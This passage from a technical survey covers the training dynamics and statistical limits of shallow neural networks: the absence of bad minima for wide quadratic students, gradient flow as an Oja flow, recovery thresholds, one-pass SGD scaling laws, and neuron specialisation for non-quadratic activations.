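The formulas so far describe either an ideal estimator or the global minimum of a training loss. A real network starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss. It could stop at a poor local minimum, find a different perfect fit from the one the formula describes, or approach the minimum too slowly. The outcome depends on the student's width, the weight decay, and whether training reuses its examples.

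### Why a wide student has no bad local minima

When the student is at least as wide as the input, every local minimum of its training loss is global. Maillard and colleagues credit this result to a 2018 paper by Simon Du and Jason Lee. For the squared loss with weight decay, the argument is short.

The loss, including weight decay, is a convex function $F(S)$ of the feature matrix. Let $G$ be its gradient with respect to $S$, and let $W$ be a local minimum. Suppose first that the rank of $W$ is below $m$. We can then mix the neurons, without changing the network's output, until one of them has zero weights. This spare neuron gives us two facts and a conclusion:

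- Giving the spare neuron small weights $\epsilon v$ adds a multiple of $\epsilon^2vv^\top$ to $S$ and so changes the loss by a positive multiple of $\epsilon^2\,v^\top Gv$. At a local minimum this cannot be negative for any $v$, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.
- The gradient with respect to the weights vanishes, so $WG=0$ and therefore $\mathrm{Tr}[GS]=0$.
- By convexity, any other matrix $S'$ without negative eigenvalues satisfies $F(S')\ge F(S)+\mathrm{Tr}[G(S'-S)]=F(S)+\mathrm{Tr}[GS']\ge F(S)$. The local minimum is therefore global.

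A student with $m>d$ always has a spare neuron, because $W$ has rank at most $d$. If $m=d$ and no neuron is spare, $W$ is invertible, so $WG=0$ implies $G=0$ and the minimum is again global.

A narrower student may have all its neurons in use, and then the argument fails. For example, suppose $d=2$, the teacher has the single neuron $(1,0)$, and the three inputs are $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, $(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$ and $(\sqrt2,0)$. Ignoring scale factors, the teacher labels each input 1. A student whose only neuron is $(0,0.58)$ outputs $1/3$, $1/3$ and $-1/3$, so its total squared error is $8/3$. Every small change to this neuron raises the error, so gradient descent stays there, even though the teacher's weights give zero error. A student with a second neuron escapes this point, because giving that neuron the weights $(\epsilon,0)$ lowers the error.

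### Gradient flow as denoising

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Simon Martin, Giulio Biroli and Francis Bach study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a fixed training set of order $d^2$ examples. Training reuses these examples, so the weights at any moment depend on the data through the whole training history. For large $d$, they derive an equivalent equation that does not involve individual examples. It contains the teacher's matrix, a Gaussian noise matrix that changes over time, and a memory term that sums over all earlier states of the network.

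They then assume that late in training the memory reaches back only a short way and the noise matrix stops changing. If $V$ denotes the student's weights, rescaled so that $S=V^\top V$, the equation becomes, up to the unit of time,

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2r\,V\big(A-V^\top V\big),\qquad A=S^*+s\,\xi-\tau I$$

This is gradient flow on the squared distance between $S$ and $A$. Training on examples therefore amounts to fitting a noisy copy of the teacher's matrix with every eigenvalue lowered by $\tau$, the same matrix as in the analysis of the global minimum. The factor $r = 1-p/n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters the student effectively fits, sets the speed of training and the curvature of the loss around the solution. When weight decay vanishes and the student can fit every label, $r$ goes to zero and the loss becomes flat around the solution, as expected if many perfect fits surround it.

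The equation is an Oja flow, named after Erkki Oja, who introduced it in 1982 as a model for finding the principal components of data. If $S$ and $A$ share their eigenvectors, the strength $z$ of a direction with eigenvalue $a$ follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=4r\,z\,(a-z)$$

A direction with positive $a$ grows until $z=a$, and one with negative $a$ shrinks to zero. From a random start, the flow almost surely converges to a solution that keeps the $m$ largest positive eigenvalues of $A$. Girardin and colleagues obtained the same solution for narrow students with the replica method.

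### Enough neurons to behave like a full-width student

A narrow student gives the same result as a full-width one if it has at least as many neurons as $A$ has positive eigenvalues. In the earlier example of a teacher with 60 neurons in dimension 300 and about 26,000 noiseless labels, $A$ has 99 positive eigenvalues, 60 from the teacher and 39 from noise. A student with 99 neurons should therefore end at the same matrix as one with 300, provided $\lambda\sqrt m$ stays the same. More weight decay lowers the required width, and label noise tends to raise it.

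The training loss of a student with 150 neurons in dimension 300 could have bad minima, so convexity does not guarantee that gradient training reaches the predicted solutions. By the spare-neuron argument, any such minimum would have to use all 150 neurons. According to the equations, gradient flow does not end at a bad minimum.

Below this width the student cannot represent the best matrix, and the evidence that it reaches its own global minimum is less direct. Martin, Biroli and Bach add random noise to gradient flow and calculate the distribution of weights after a long time. As the noise vanishes, such a distribution concentrates on the global minima of the loss, and their formula for the distribution reduces to the gradient-flow equations. The calculation needs its own assumptions about late training, so it supports the claim that the student reaches its global minimum but does not prove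 it.

Narrow students also train more slowly. Eigenvalues of $A$ within about $1/t$ of the deciding threshold have not settled by time $t$, and they make up a fraction of order $1/t$ of the spectrum. For a student with enough neurons, the threshold is zero, so each unsettled direction contributes an error of only about $1/t^2$, and the mean squared distance to the final matrix falls as $1/t^3$. For a narrower student, the threshold separates the eigenvalues it keeps from those it discards, so each unsettled direction contributes an error of order one, and the squared distance falls only as $1/t$. Reducing the squared distance by a factor of 1000 takes the first student 10 times as long and the second 1000 times as long. At finite $d$, convergence becomes exponential after a time of order $d$.

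In simulations with $\kappa=0.4$, $\kappa^*=0.3$ and noisy labels, the test error first fell and then rose during training, and it rose more when there were more examples. Stopping early would have given a better student, although the formulas correctly describe the student at the end of training.

The parts of this theory have different standings:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| No bad local minima for $m\ge d$ | proved |
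| Equation with noise and memory | derived with non-rigorous methods from physics |
| Gaussian matrices can replace the $X_i$ throughout training | conjectured; simulations at $d=150$ agree closely |
| Short memory and constant noise late in training | assumed; final errors and spectra agree with simulations |
| End point and convergence rates of the Oja flow | proved |
| Recovery threshold for vanishing weight decay | follows from the equations above |
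| Recovery threshold without weight decay | conjectured from simulations |

The assumption about late training passes a stability check when the student is wide enough to represent all positive eigenvalues. For narrower students, the average response of the solution to a small disturbance grows as $\log d$, which might mean the assumption fails in very large dimensions. Simulations at $d=100$ with $\kappa=0.35$ and $\kappa^*=0.3$, mostly in this narrower range, still matched the predicted errors and spectra.

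### Recovery thresholds for both widths

With noiseless labels and vanishing weight decay, the equations give the sample ratio at which gradient flow recovers the teacher. For $\kappa^*\le\kappa\le1$ and $\kappa^*<1$ it is

$$\alpha=\kappa^*-\frac{\kappa^{*2}}2+\frac{(1-\kappa^*)^2}2\int_{\max(c,\omega)}^2x\,(x-c)\,\rho_{\text{sc}}(x)\,dx$$

where $\rho_{\text{sc}}$ is again the semicircle density. The number $\omega$ accounts for the student's width: a fraction $(\kappa-\kappa^*)/(1-\kappa^*)$ of the semicircle lies above it. The number $c$ measures the cut relative to the noise and solves

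$$\kappa^*c=(1-\kappa^*)\int_{\max(c,\omega)}^2(x-c)\,\rho_{\text{sc}}(x)\,dx$$

When the widths match, $\omega=2$ and the integral vanishes, leaving the optimal student's threshold. A wider student's spare neurons fit the largest noise eigenvalues, and suppressing these requires more labels. Once $\omega$ falls below $c$, the cut removes the additional noise eigenvalues, so adding more neurons has no effect.

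For gradient flow without any weight decay, Martin, Biroli and Bach conjecture a different threshold, the smaller of two numbers. One is $\kappa-\kappa^2/2$, which counts the free parameters of the student's feature matrix. The other is the interpolation threshold for that width. For $d=300$ and a teacher with 60 neurons, the formulas give these numbers of labels:

| Student width $m$ | Recovery, vanishing weight decay | Recovery, no weight decay (conjecture) | Interpolation threshold |
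|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16,200 | 16,200 | 16,200 |
| 75 | 20,500 | 19,700 | 21,600 |
| 90 | 22,200 | 23,000 | 25,200 |
| 120 | 23,000 | 28,800 | 29,100 |
| 300 | 23,000 | 30,600 | 30,600 |

Extra width raises the number of labels needed by up to about 40% with vanishing weight decay, and by almost 90% without weight decay. The thresholds in the first column stop growing at about 131 neurons, and those in the other two at 180. A student that is slightly too wide does better without weight decay, while a much wider one does better with vanishing weight decay, so the two procedures lead to different solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

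Without weight decay, the result of training also depends on the initial weights. In simulations with $\kappa=0.7$ and $\kappa^*=0.5$, changing their variance had a considerable effect on the test error below the interpolation threshold and no visible effect above it. Earlier work on matrix sensing found that very small initial weights favour solutions with a small nuclear norm, much as weak weight decay does.

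### Gradient descent as a sampler

Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent without weight decay on students of the same width as the teacher, $\kappa=\kappa^*=1/2$, in dimensions 100 and 200. They drew the initial weights from the same Gaussian distribution as the teacher's. On noiseless labels, the final test error was very close to twice the Bayes-optimal error at every sample size below the recovery threshold. When they averaged the predictions of students trained on the same data from 64 random starts, the error was almost exactly Bayes-optimal.

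A random draw from the posterior also has twice the optimal error. Maillard and colleagues therefore conjecture that, in this setting, randomly initialised gradient descent samples from the posterior. This is surprising, since gradient descent only tries to minimise the loss and the problem is not convex at this width.

They suggest this happens because the data fix only the part of $S$ that the measured matrices span. The rest of the student's matrix is left over from the start, and averaging over starts removes it. One can verify this exactly in a simpler case, where gradient descent acts directly on the entries of $S$, as in linear regression, starting from $S_0$. Every step adds a linear combination of the matrices $X_i$, so training ends at $S_0+P(S^*-S_0)$, where $P$ projects onto their span. The remaining error is the part of $S^*-S_0$ outside the span. If $S_0$ and $S^*$ are independent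 draws from the same distribution, the expected squared error is twice that of the average of the solutions from many starts.

This calculation does not explain the experiment, because training a quadratic network updates $W$ instead of $S$, and the network's $S$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. It does suggest why the distribution of the initial weights matters. With a much larger or smaller $S_0$, the leftover part would have the wrong size, and the factor of two would disappear. The sensitivity to initial variance in the later simulations is consistent with this.

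With label noise, gradient training no longer always matches the predicted optimum. At noise equivalent to $\Delta\approx0.26$, averaging over initializations still came close to the optimum when there were few examples. Above a sample ratio of $\alpha\approx0.3$, all initializations led to the same function, so averaging had no effect and the error stayed above the optimum. The sample ratio at which initializations begin to give the same function is the recovery threshold, 0.375, for noiseless labels, and it falls to about 0.2 for very strong noise. For training without weight decay, this ratio corresponds to the point where the loss stops having many minima.

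### A fresh example at every step

One-pass training never reuses an example, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test error. With small enough steps, the weights follow gradient flow on the test error. In the Oja flow, the noise and the memory disappear and $A$ becomes $S^*$.

Ben Arous and colleagues analyse this flow for teachers whose eigenvalues fall as $j^{-\gamma}$, with a teacher width that grows more slowly than $d$. Let $q_j$ be the share of teacher direction $j$ that lies in the space spanned by the student's neurons. If the directions do not influence each other, then in suitable units of time

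$$\frac{dq_j}{dt}=j^{-\gamma}\,q_j\,(1-q_j)$$

A randomly initialized student starts with $q_j\approx m/d$. At first $q_j$ grows exponentially, but it starts so small that it stays near zero until $t\approx j^\gamma\log(d/m)$, when it rises quickly to 1. The student learns strong directions first, and the error drops suddenly as it learns each one.

For $\gamma=1$, let us measure time in units of the wait for the first direction. After times 1, 2, 3 and 10, when the corresponding direction has just been learned, the remaining error is 39%, 24%, 17% and 6% of its initial value. In general, a student has learned about $t^{1/\gamma}$ directions by time $t$, so the sum over the remaining ones gives

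$$E\sim t^{-(2\gamma-1)/\gamma}+m^{1-2\gamma}$$

for $\gamma>1/2$, where the second term comes from directions for which the student has no room. The sudden gains add up to a smooth power law.

The individual steps are hard to see even in large dimensions. Each $q_j$ waits $\log(d/m)$ units of its own time scale, then takes about 4.4 units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. For $d=10^6$ and $m=10$ the wait is 11.5 units, and from the third direction onward each rise overlaps with the next, so only two steps are visible before the curve becomes smooth.

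The directions do interact at the start, because the student's neurons overlap with all of them. Ben Arous and colleagues handle this by comparing the true solution with two simpler ones in which the directions evolve separately. The flow preserves order, so a matrix that starts larger stays larger. The simpler solutions therefore bound the true one from above and below, and they converge to the same limit. Their theorem for $\gamma>1/2$ covers students of fixed width. For $\gamma<1/2$, the strengths fall so slowly that the student needs a width proportional to the teacher's and a training time of about $m^*\log d$.

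The result also holds for actual one-pass gradient steps when the student's neurons are kept orthonormal during training and their strengths are then fitted on about $m^2$ fresh examples, up to logarithms. For $\gamma>1/2$, about $d$ examples times a power of $\log d$ suffice, whereas a network in the lazy regime needs about $d^2$. When all teacher strengths are equal, the requirement is about $m^*d$, the number of unknown weights, up to logarithms. For strengths between these cases it is $m^{*\,1+\gamma}d$, which the researchers suspect is more than necessary. Steps without the orthonormality constraint gave the same kind of power law in a simulation with $d=3200$, 2400 teacher neurons and $\gamma=1$.

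These exponents describe progress in training time and are not directly comparable to the exponents for reused data. For noiseless labels, the error at the global minimum of the training loss falls as $(n/d)^{1-2\gamma}$, and this exponent equals the one-pass exponent only at $\gamma=1$. The one-pass theorem covers a fixed number of directions and a step size smaller than $1/d$ by a power of $\log d$, so replacing $t$ with $n/d$ does not extend its curve to a large number of directions.

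Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, found that sudden gains also add up to a smooth power law for activations without a quadratic part. Each direction then takes even longer to start growing, but the directions influence each other less. With a quadratic activation, the student can rotate its neurons freely, which makes the directions depend on each other and the analysis harder.

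### Does extra width shorten the wait?

Before the first gain, training goes through a plateau where the loss barely changes. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies this plateau for small fixed widths, orthogonal teacher neurons of equal strength, and noiseless labels. The student's neurons first adjust their lengths, which lowers the loss without aligning them with the teacher's neurons. Their overlaps with the teacher's neurons then grow exponentially from about $1/\sqrt d$.

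With the learning rate proportional to $m$, which numerically gave the fastest training, the loss falls on the plateau by a fraction

$$\frac4d\cdot\frac{e^{16t/m^*}-1}{1+\frac2{m^*}-\frac m{m+2}}$$

The student's width appears only in the denominator, and the time scale $m^*/16$ depends on the teacher alone. For $m^*=3$ and $d=10{,}000$, extending the formula to the point where the loss has halved gives a time of 1.35 for a student with 3 neurons and 1.26 for an arbitrarily wide one. The plateau is a saddle with roughly $m^*/d$ as many downhill directions as flat ones, and the student's width hardly affects this ratio either.

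Width matters more for where training ends in weight space. Since mixing neurons leaves the function unchanged, the perfect students form a continuous family with $mm^*-m^*(m^*+1)/2$ dimensions. Bocchi and colleagues show that small-step training ends at the member closest to the initial weights. A quantity computed from the overlaps with the teacher stays constant during training and determines which member training reaches. All members have zero test error, so they make the same predictions.

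Extra width can help more on a fixed training set. In *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026) calculate the curvature of the loss at random initial weights, with $n$ proportional to $d$. Their loss divides each squared error by the label plus a constant. Above a certain $n/d$, the direction of steepest downward curvature at these initial weights already correlates with the teacher's neurons. Widening the student generally lowers this threshold, but raises it slightly in a few cases. For a very wide student, the threshold approaches $n=m^*d/2$, where the optimal student starts to improve on a guess.

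The curvature depends on the student's initial outputs, whose randomness adds noise. A wide student averages over many neurons, so its initial output is nearly the same for every input, and this noise disappears. In one-pass training, small steps already average out such noise over fresh examples, which may be why width helps so little there. Annesi and colleagues give only preliminary results on training, so it remains unclear how much of the gain at the start carries over to a full run.

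### When the activation is not quadratic

For other activations, one-pass training begins much like training a quadratic network. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* treats a student and a teacher of equal width, proportional to $d$, with noiseless labels and all readouts equal to 1. It expands the activation in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. During this stage, each student neuron has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with any teacher neuron, and a few equations for collective quantities describe the test error.

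A third stage starts when many student neurons each align with one particular teacher neuron. Let $r$ be the lowest degree above two in the activation's expansion. The predicted number of steps, and hence of examples, is of order

$$\frac{d^{\,r}}{(\log d)^{r-2}}$$

One can understand the main factor from a 2021 result of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath. One-pass training needs about $d^{\,r-1}$ examples to find a single neuron whose expansion starts at degree $r>2$, and here it must find of order $d$ neurons. So an activation with a cubic part needs about $d^3/\log d$ examples, although the network has only about $d^2$ weights. For ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero, $r=4$ and the number rises to $d^4/(\log d)^2$.

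Learning the linear and quadratic parts first shortens the time before the third stage by a constant factor, because errors in these parts would otherwise add fluctuations to every gradient. A purely quadratic activation has no higher-order part, so training has no third stage.

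## Other activation functions: recovering individual features

A student with a quadratic activation cannot identify its teacher's individual neurons, because neurons can be mixed without changing the feature matrix. With almost any other activation, the student can identify them given enough data. The error then depends largely on the readout weights, and the eigenvalues of $S^*$ no longer determine it on their own.

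### The parts of an activation

The Hermite polynomials $u$, $u^2-1$, $u^3-3u$ and so on are uncorrelated when $u$ is a standard Gaussian number. Any reasonable activation is a sum of them:

$$\sigma(u)=\mu_0+\mu_1u+\frac{\mu_2}{2}(u^2-1)+\frac{\mu_3}{6}(u^3-3u)+\dots,\qquad \mu_\ell=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(u)]$$

where $\mathrm{He}_\ell$ is the polynomial of degree $\ell$. The part of degree $\ell$ has variance $\mu_\ell^2/\ell!$, and the variances add up to the total. The constant $\mu_0$ only shifts all labels. The other parts have these shares of the variance:

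| Activation | Linear | Quadratic | Degree three and higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2-1$ | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| ReLU | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| $\tanh(2u)$ | 84% | 0 | 16% |

Each part combines the teacher's weights differently. The linear part depends only on the vector $\sum_k a_k^*w_k^*$, and the quadratic part only on the matrix $S^*$, which includes the readouts. The cubic part depends on an array whose entries are sums of products of three weights. In dimension 1,000, the vector has 1,000 entries, the matrix about 500,000 and the array about 167 million. With $n\sim d^2$ examples, a student learns the vector almost perfectly and the matrix in part, but it cannot learn the array entry by entry. It can learn the cubic part only by finding the weights that determine all the entries.

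The cubic part also makes the neurons identifiable. Take the neurons $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose squares give the same sum after a turn by 45 degrees. Their cubes give $x_1^3+x_2^3$ before the turn and

$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^3+(x_2-x_1)^3}{2\sqrt2}=\frac{x_2^3+3x_1^2x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

after it, which is a different function. In general, only swapping neurons with equal readouts still leaves the function unchanged. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, compare the sizes of these two ambiguities. For a teacher with 500 neurons, the order of the neurons is worth about 3,800 bits, which is negligible next to several hundred thousand labels. The rotations of a quadratic teacher have 124,750 free parameters, which is comparable to the number of labels.

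### With few data, the spectrum still decides

A student can match the quadratic part through many weak overlaps, without resembling any single teacher neuron, but the parts of degree three and higher require a strong overlap between individual neurons. Random weight vectors have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt d$. In dimension 1000, with 500 neurons in each network, the squared overlaps of one student neuron with all the teacher neurons are about $1/1000$ each and add up to about 0.5. The cubed overlaps add up to at most about 0.016, and this sum vanishes as $d$ grows.

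Until such overlaps appear, the higher parts act like additional label noise. Their total variance is $g(1)$, where

$$g(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,q^\ell$$

If we subtract the linear part and divide the labels by $\mu_2/2$, we get a quadratic network whose label noise has variance $4(\Delta+g(1))/\mu_2^2$. Let $E$ be the Bayes-optimal error of this quadratic network, in the earlier convention of half the mean squared error. The mean squared error for the original activation is then

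$$\varepsilon=g(1)+\frac{\mu_2^2}{2}\,E$$

Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, in which the spectrum of $S^*$ determines the error, as it does for a quadratic network with noisier labels. Even noiseless labels from a ReLU teacher behave like quadratic labels with noise $\Delta\approx0.28$. For a ReLU teacher much wider than the input, with noiseless labels and $\alpha=1$, the formula gives $\varepsilon\approx0.020$, of which 0.011 comes from the higher part that the student cannot learn yet.

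For $\tanh(2u)$ and other odd activations, $\mu_2=0$, so the matrix $S^*$ drops out. After the student learns the linear part, its error stays at 0.103 until it can find individual neurons.

### The specialisation transition

At a certain sample ratio, the optimal student begins to align its neurons with the teacher's, and its error drops below that of the universal phase. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) locates this point by comparing two groups of students in the posterior. Unaligned students fit the data less well than aligned ones but are far more numerous. Each additional example shifts posterior weight toward the aligned students, and the transition occurs when their total weight exceeds that of the unaligned ones.

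If all readouts are equal, nearly all neurons align at the same sample ratio. If the readouts differ, the neurons with the largest readouts align first. *Statistical physics of deep learning* includes a test in dimension 200 with 100 teacher neurons, whose readouts take the values $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$ in equal numbers. With the activation $\tanh(2u)$, the neurons with readouts $\pm3/\sqrt5$ align first, which accounts for most of the improvement. The others align at about $\alpha=5$. With Gaussian readouts, there are infinitely many transitions in the limit of large $d$.

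The simulations sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates the motion of a particle through the space of weights. They started at the teacher's own weights, and their errors closely followed the predicted curves. This confirms the predicted error of aligned students, but it doesn't show that anyone could find such students from a random start.

The distribution of the teacher's weights matters too. According to Barbier and colleagues, weights of $\pm1$ give the same limiting error as Gaussian weights only in the universal phase. Rotating a matrix of $\pm1$ entries generally produces entries other than $\pm1$, so a prior that allows only $\pm1$ weights rules out almost all rotations. With enough data, a student with this prior finds the individual neurons even when the activation is purely quadratic.

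The formulas are conjectures that combine the replica method with an integral over rotations from random matrix theory. *Statistical physics of deep learning* presents them as probably exact for one hidden layer when $\mu_2=0$ and possibly approximate otherwise. The second case can be tested on a quadratic teacher with Gaussian weights, where the correct answer is known. No alignment is possible there, yet the numerical solution of the equations has aligned neurons when $\kappa^*$ is below about 1. Its free entropy differs from the correct value by at most about 1%, so the discrepancy could come from numerical error rather than from inexact formulas. Imposing zero alignment recovers the exact result of Xu and colleagues.

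### A threshold for each neuron

Nguyen and Barbier study activations with $\mu_2=0$ and readouts of any size. Let $v_i=a_i^*/\sqrt{m^*}$, ordered from strongest to weakest and scaled so that $\sum_iv_i^2=1$. Their Bayes-optimal student is given the readouts, but this does not change the limiting error because there are only $m^*$ readouts compared with $m^*d$ weights.

They consider one neuron at a time. For neuron $i$, the student subtracts its best prediction of all the other neurons from each label. The errors in this prediction are sums of many small contributions, so they behave like Gaussian noise whose variance is nearly the student's mean squared error $\varepsilon$. What is left is a problem with a single unknown neuron, $v_i\,\sigma(u_i)$ plus noise of variance $\Delta+\varepsilon$. Its difficulty depends on one signal-to-noise ratio:

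$$\mathrm{snr}_i=\frac nd\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

Let $q_i$ be the overlap between the teacher's neuron and the corresponding neuron in a random draw from the posterior, so that 0 means no information and 1 means perfect knowledge. It is the value of $q$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{snr}_i\,g(q)+q+\ln(1-q)$$

The first term is the gain from fitting the labels better. The other two are a cost, because few directions have a large overlap with the teacher's neuron. The errors of all neurons add up to

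$$\varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{m^*}v_i^2\,\big(g(1)-g(q_i)\big)$$

One solves these equations together, since every learned neuron lowers $\varepsilon$ and so makes the others easier to learn.

For small $q$ the penalty is about $q^2/2$, while $g(q)$ starts at degree three and is much smaller. A slight overlap is therefore always worse than none, so the best $q$ jumps from 0 to a positive value as $\mathrm{snr}_i$ increases. For a purely cubic activation of variance 1, $g(q)=q^3$, and the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.645 when $\mathrm{snr}_i$ passes 1.46. At $\mathrm{snr}_i=1.4$ the data contain no usable information about the neuron. The overlap is 0.67 at $\mathrm{snr}_i=1.5$ and 0.93 at $\mathrm{snr}_i=5$.

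As the number of examples grows, the neurons pass the threshold in order of their readouts, and the error drops suddenly at each step. One-pass training finds directions in a similar order, but here the steps follow from the amount of data, whatever the algorithm.

Nguyen and Barbier found that the predicted overlaps and errors closely matched those from nine Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs with the activation $\tanh(2u)$, $d=200$, $m^*=100$ and $\Delta=0.04$. However, they started each run with the neurons predicted to be learnable set to the teacher's values and the rest set randomly. The runs therefore test the predicted overlaps and errors, but not the predicted number of learnable neurons.

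### Effective width and scaling laws

The effective width $K$ is now the number of neurons above the threshold. Each of them adds an error of order $d/n$, and each neuron below it adds its full variance $g(1)\,v_i^2$. With the cubic activation, the error of a learned neuron is between 1.00 and 1.07 times $(\Delta+\varepsilon)d/n$, so

$$\varepsilon\approx(\Delta+\varepsilon)\,\frac{Kd}{n}+g(1)\sum_{i>K}v_i^2$$

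Suppose the readouts fall as $1/i$, with $d=200$, $m^*=100$, $\Delta=0.1$ and the cubic activation. A student that has learned nothing has an error of 1. With 20,000 examples the equations give $K=16$ and $\varepsilon\approx0.056$, and with 80,000 they give $K=37$ and $\varepsilon\approx0.022$. The weakest neuron becomes learnable at about 500,000 examples. After that, more data only refines the neurons, and the error approaches $\Delta\,m^*d/n$. Here $m^*d$ is the number of weights in the teacher, whereas a quadratic teacher has $m^*(m^*-1)/2$ fewer parameters to learn.

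When the readouts fall as $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, the effective width and the error scale as they do for power-law eigenvalues, with $\beta$ in place of $\gamma$: $K\sim(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ and $\varepsilon\sim Kd/n$. This holds until $n\sim m^{*\,2\beta}d$. Beyond that, $K=m^*$ and $\varepsilon\sim m^*d/n$. If $\beta<1/2$, many neurons have nearly equal readouts and become learnable at nearly the same $n$, so the error falls faster than $1/n$ just before all of them are learned.

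Learnability thus depends strongly on how unequal the readouts are. Nguyen and Barbier derive the following orders of magnitude for $n\sim d^2$ and $m^*\sim d$:

| Readouts | Bayes-optimal error | Effective width |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size, or power law with $\beta<1/2$ | constant | $d$ |
| Power law with $\beta=1/2$ | $\ln\ln d/\ln d$ | $d/\ln d$ |
| Power law with $\beta>1/2$ | $d^{-1+1/(2\beta)}$ | $d^{1/(2\beta)}$ |
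| Exponentially decaying | $\ln d/d$ | $\ln d$ |
| A fixed number of nonzero readouts | $1/d$ | constant |

The derivation assumes that the prediction errors are Gaussian and that the overlaps hardly fluctuate. Nguyen and Barbier don't prove either assumption, apart from showing in one special case that different neurons overlap only weakly.

### Trained students

A teacher neuron below the threshold has the same effect as label noise. A teacher with 100 neurons, of which 21 are learnable, is therefore about as hard to learn as one with only those 21 and noisier labels. A student with more than 21 neurons may use the extra ones to fit noise.

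Nguyen and Barbier tested this by training students with Adam. The teacher had 100 neurons, the activation $\tanh(2u)$ and readouts falling as $1/i$, in dimension 200 with $\Delta=0.01$. They trained each student for 10,000 passes over the data and averaged the results over nine runs. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than a 100-neuron student. For these settings, the equations above give an effective width of about 21.

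At every reported sample size, the error fell as the student became wider, then rose beyond a critical width. As in the quadratic network, the fall followed $m^{1-2\beta}$, which here is $1/m$. The error followed the Bayes-optimal exponents in $n$ both when the student had the calculated effective width and when it had the best width from a search over 10, 20 and so on up to 100. These exponents were $-1/2$ while new neurons were becoming learnable and $-1$ afterwards.

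With the largest training sets, the slope became flatter than $-1$ because Adam failed to learn the weakest 5% or so of the neurons. The experiments don't show whether this failure is a limit on all efficient algorithms or a result of the training settings. Also, according to the equations, the second regime starts at about 650,000 examples when $m^*=100$, so each power law covers only a fairly short range.

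### Targets with few neurons

*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rates for a different kind of teacher. The number of neurons $m^*$ stays fixed as $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion, and $n/d$ and $m^*$ become large only afterwards. The neurons are orthogonal, and their readouts fall as $k^{-\beta}$. Each neuron may have its own activation, which must be even and have a nonzero quadratic part.

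For $\beta>1/2$, the $k$-th neuron becomes detectable at $n\sim k^{2\beta}d$. The optimal error in the neurons' directions, weighted by their squared readouts, falls as $(n/d)^{-1+1/(2\beta)}$ up to $n\sim m^{*\,2\beta}d$ and as $m^*d/n$ afterwards. Nguyen and Barbier obtain the same exponents with different activations and widths. For $\beta<1/2$, the error does not improve until $n\sim m^*d$.

A simple algorithm attains these rates. It applies a bounded increasing function such as $y/(1+|y|)$ to each label and forms the matrix

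$$T=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{y_i}{1+|y_i|}\,x_ix_i^\top$$

Most eigenvalues of $T$ form a bulk, and a new outlier separates from it whenever another neuron becomes detectable. The eigenvectors of the outliers estimate the neurons. The algorithm does not require knowing the activations or $\beta$. In simulations with $d=2000$, ten neurons and $\beta=1$, the error changed from the slower rate to the faster one near $n/d=100$, as expected from $m^{*\,2\beta}=100$.

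Defilippis and colleagues then train a network in two steps. They use half the data to find the directions and build the first layer from random combinations of them. They fit the readouts by ridge regression on the other half. If the network is wide enough, its test error falls at the same rates. They have not ruled out a method that predicts better, because their lower bound applies only to finding the directions.

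### Readouts in place of eigenvalues

The threshold of Nguyen and Barbier has the same form as the one for quadratic teachers with power-law eigenvalues. There a feature with eigenvalue $\theta_i$ emerges when $\theta_i>s$, with $s^2=(\Delta+\varepsilon)d^2/(4n)$. If the teacher's neurons are orthogonal, its eigenvalues are proportional to its readouts, $\theta_i=\sqrt d\,v_i$, and the condition becomes

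$$\frac nd\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>\frac14$$

We can also insert the activation $u^2-1$ into the rule for a single neuron, although Nguyen and Barbier do not derive their equations for this case. Then $g(q)=2q^2$, and the gain $2\,\mathrm{snr}_i\,q^2$ exceeds the penalty $q^2/2$ when $\mathrm{snr}_i>1/4$. Above this threshold the overlap is $1-1/(4\,\mathrm{snr}_i)$, which equals the squared cosine $1-s^2/\theta_i^2$ from random matrix theory. For power-law teachers, summing the errors also reproduces the constant in the Bayes-optimal error. The main difference from activations with no quadratic part is that the overlap grows continuously from zero instead of jumping.

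For orthogonal neurons, the eigenvalues are the same as the readouts, so to find out which of them matters for other activations, we need teachers for which they differ. With $m^*=d/2$ and equal readouts, the nonzero eigenvalues of $S^*$ range from 0.12 to 4.12 if the weights are independent Gaussians, and are all equal if the neurons are orthogonal and of equal length. With a quadratic activation and noiseless labels, the optimal student needs $0.375\,d^2$ examples for the Gaussian teacher and $0.25\,d^2$ for the orthogonal one. With an activation such as $\tanh$, Nguyen and Barbier report the same limiting error for both.

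The contrast is even larger for $d$ orthogonal neurons. A quadratic student needs no data, because $S^*$ is a multiple of the identity, while a $\tanh$ student needs about $d^2$ examples to find the neurons. For activations without a quadratic part, learnability therefore depends on the ordered readouts rather than the eigenvalues of $S^*$. For ReLU, the eigenvalues determine the error before the transition. After it, the readouts determine which neurons align, while the quadratic part still contributes to the error through $S^*$.

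### What efficient algorithms can reach

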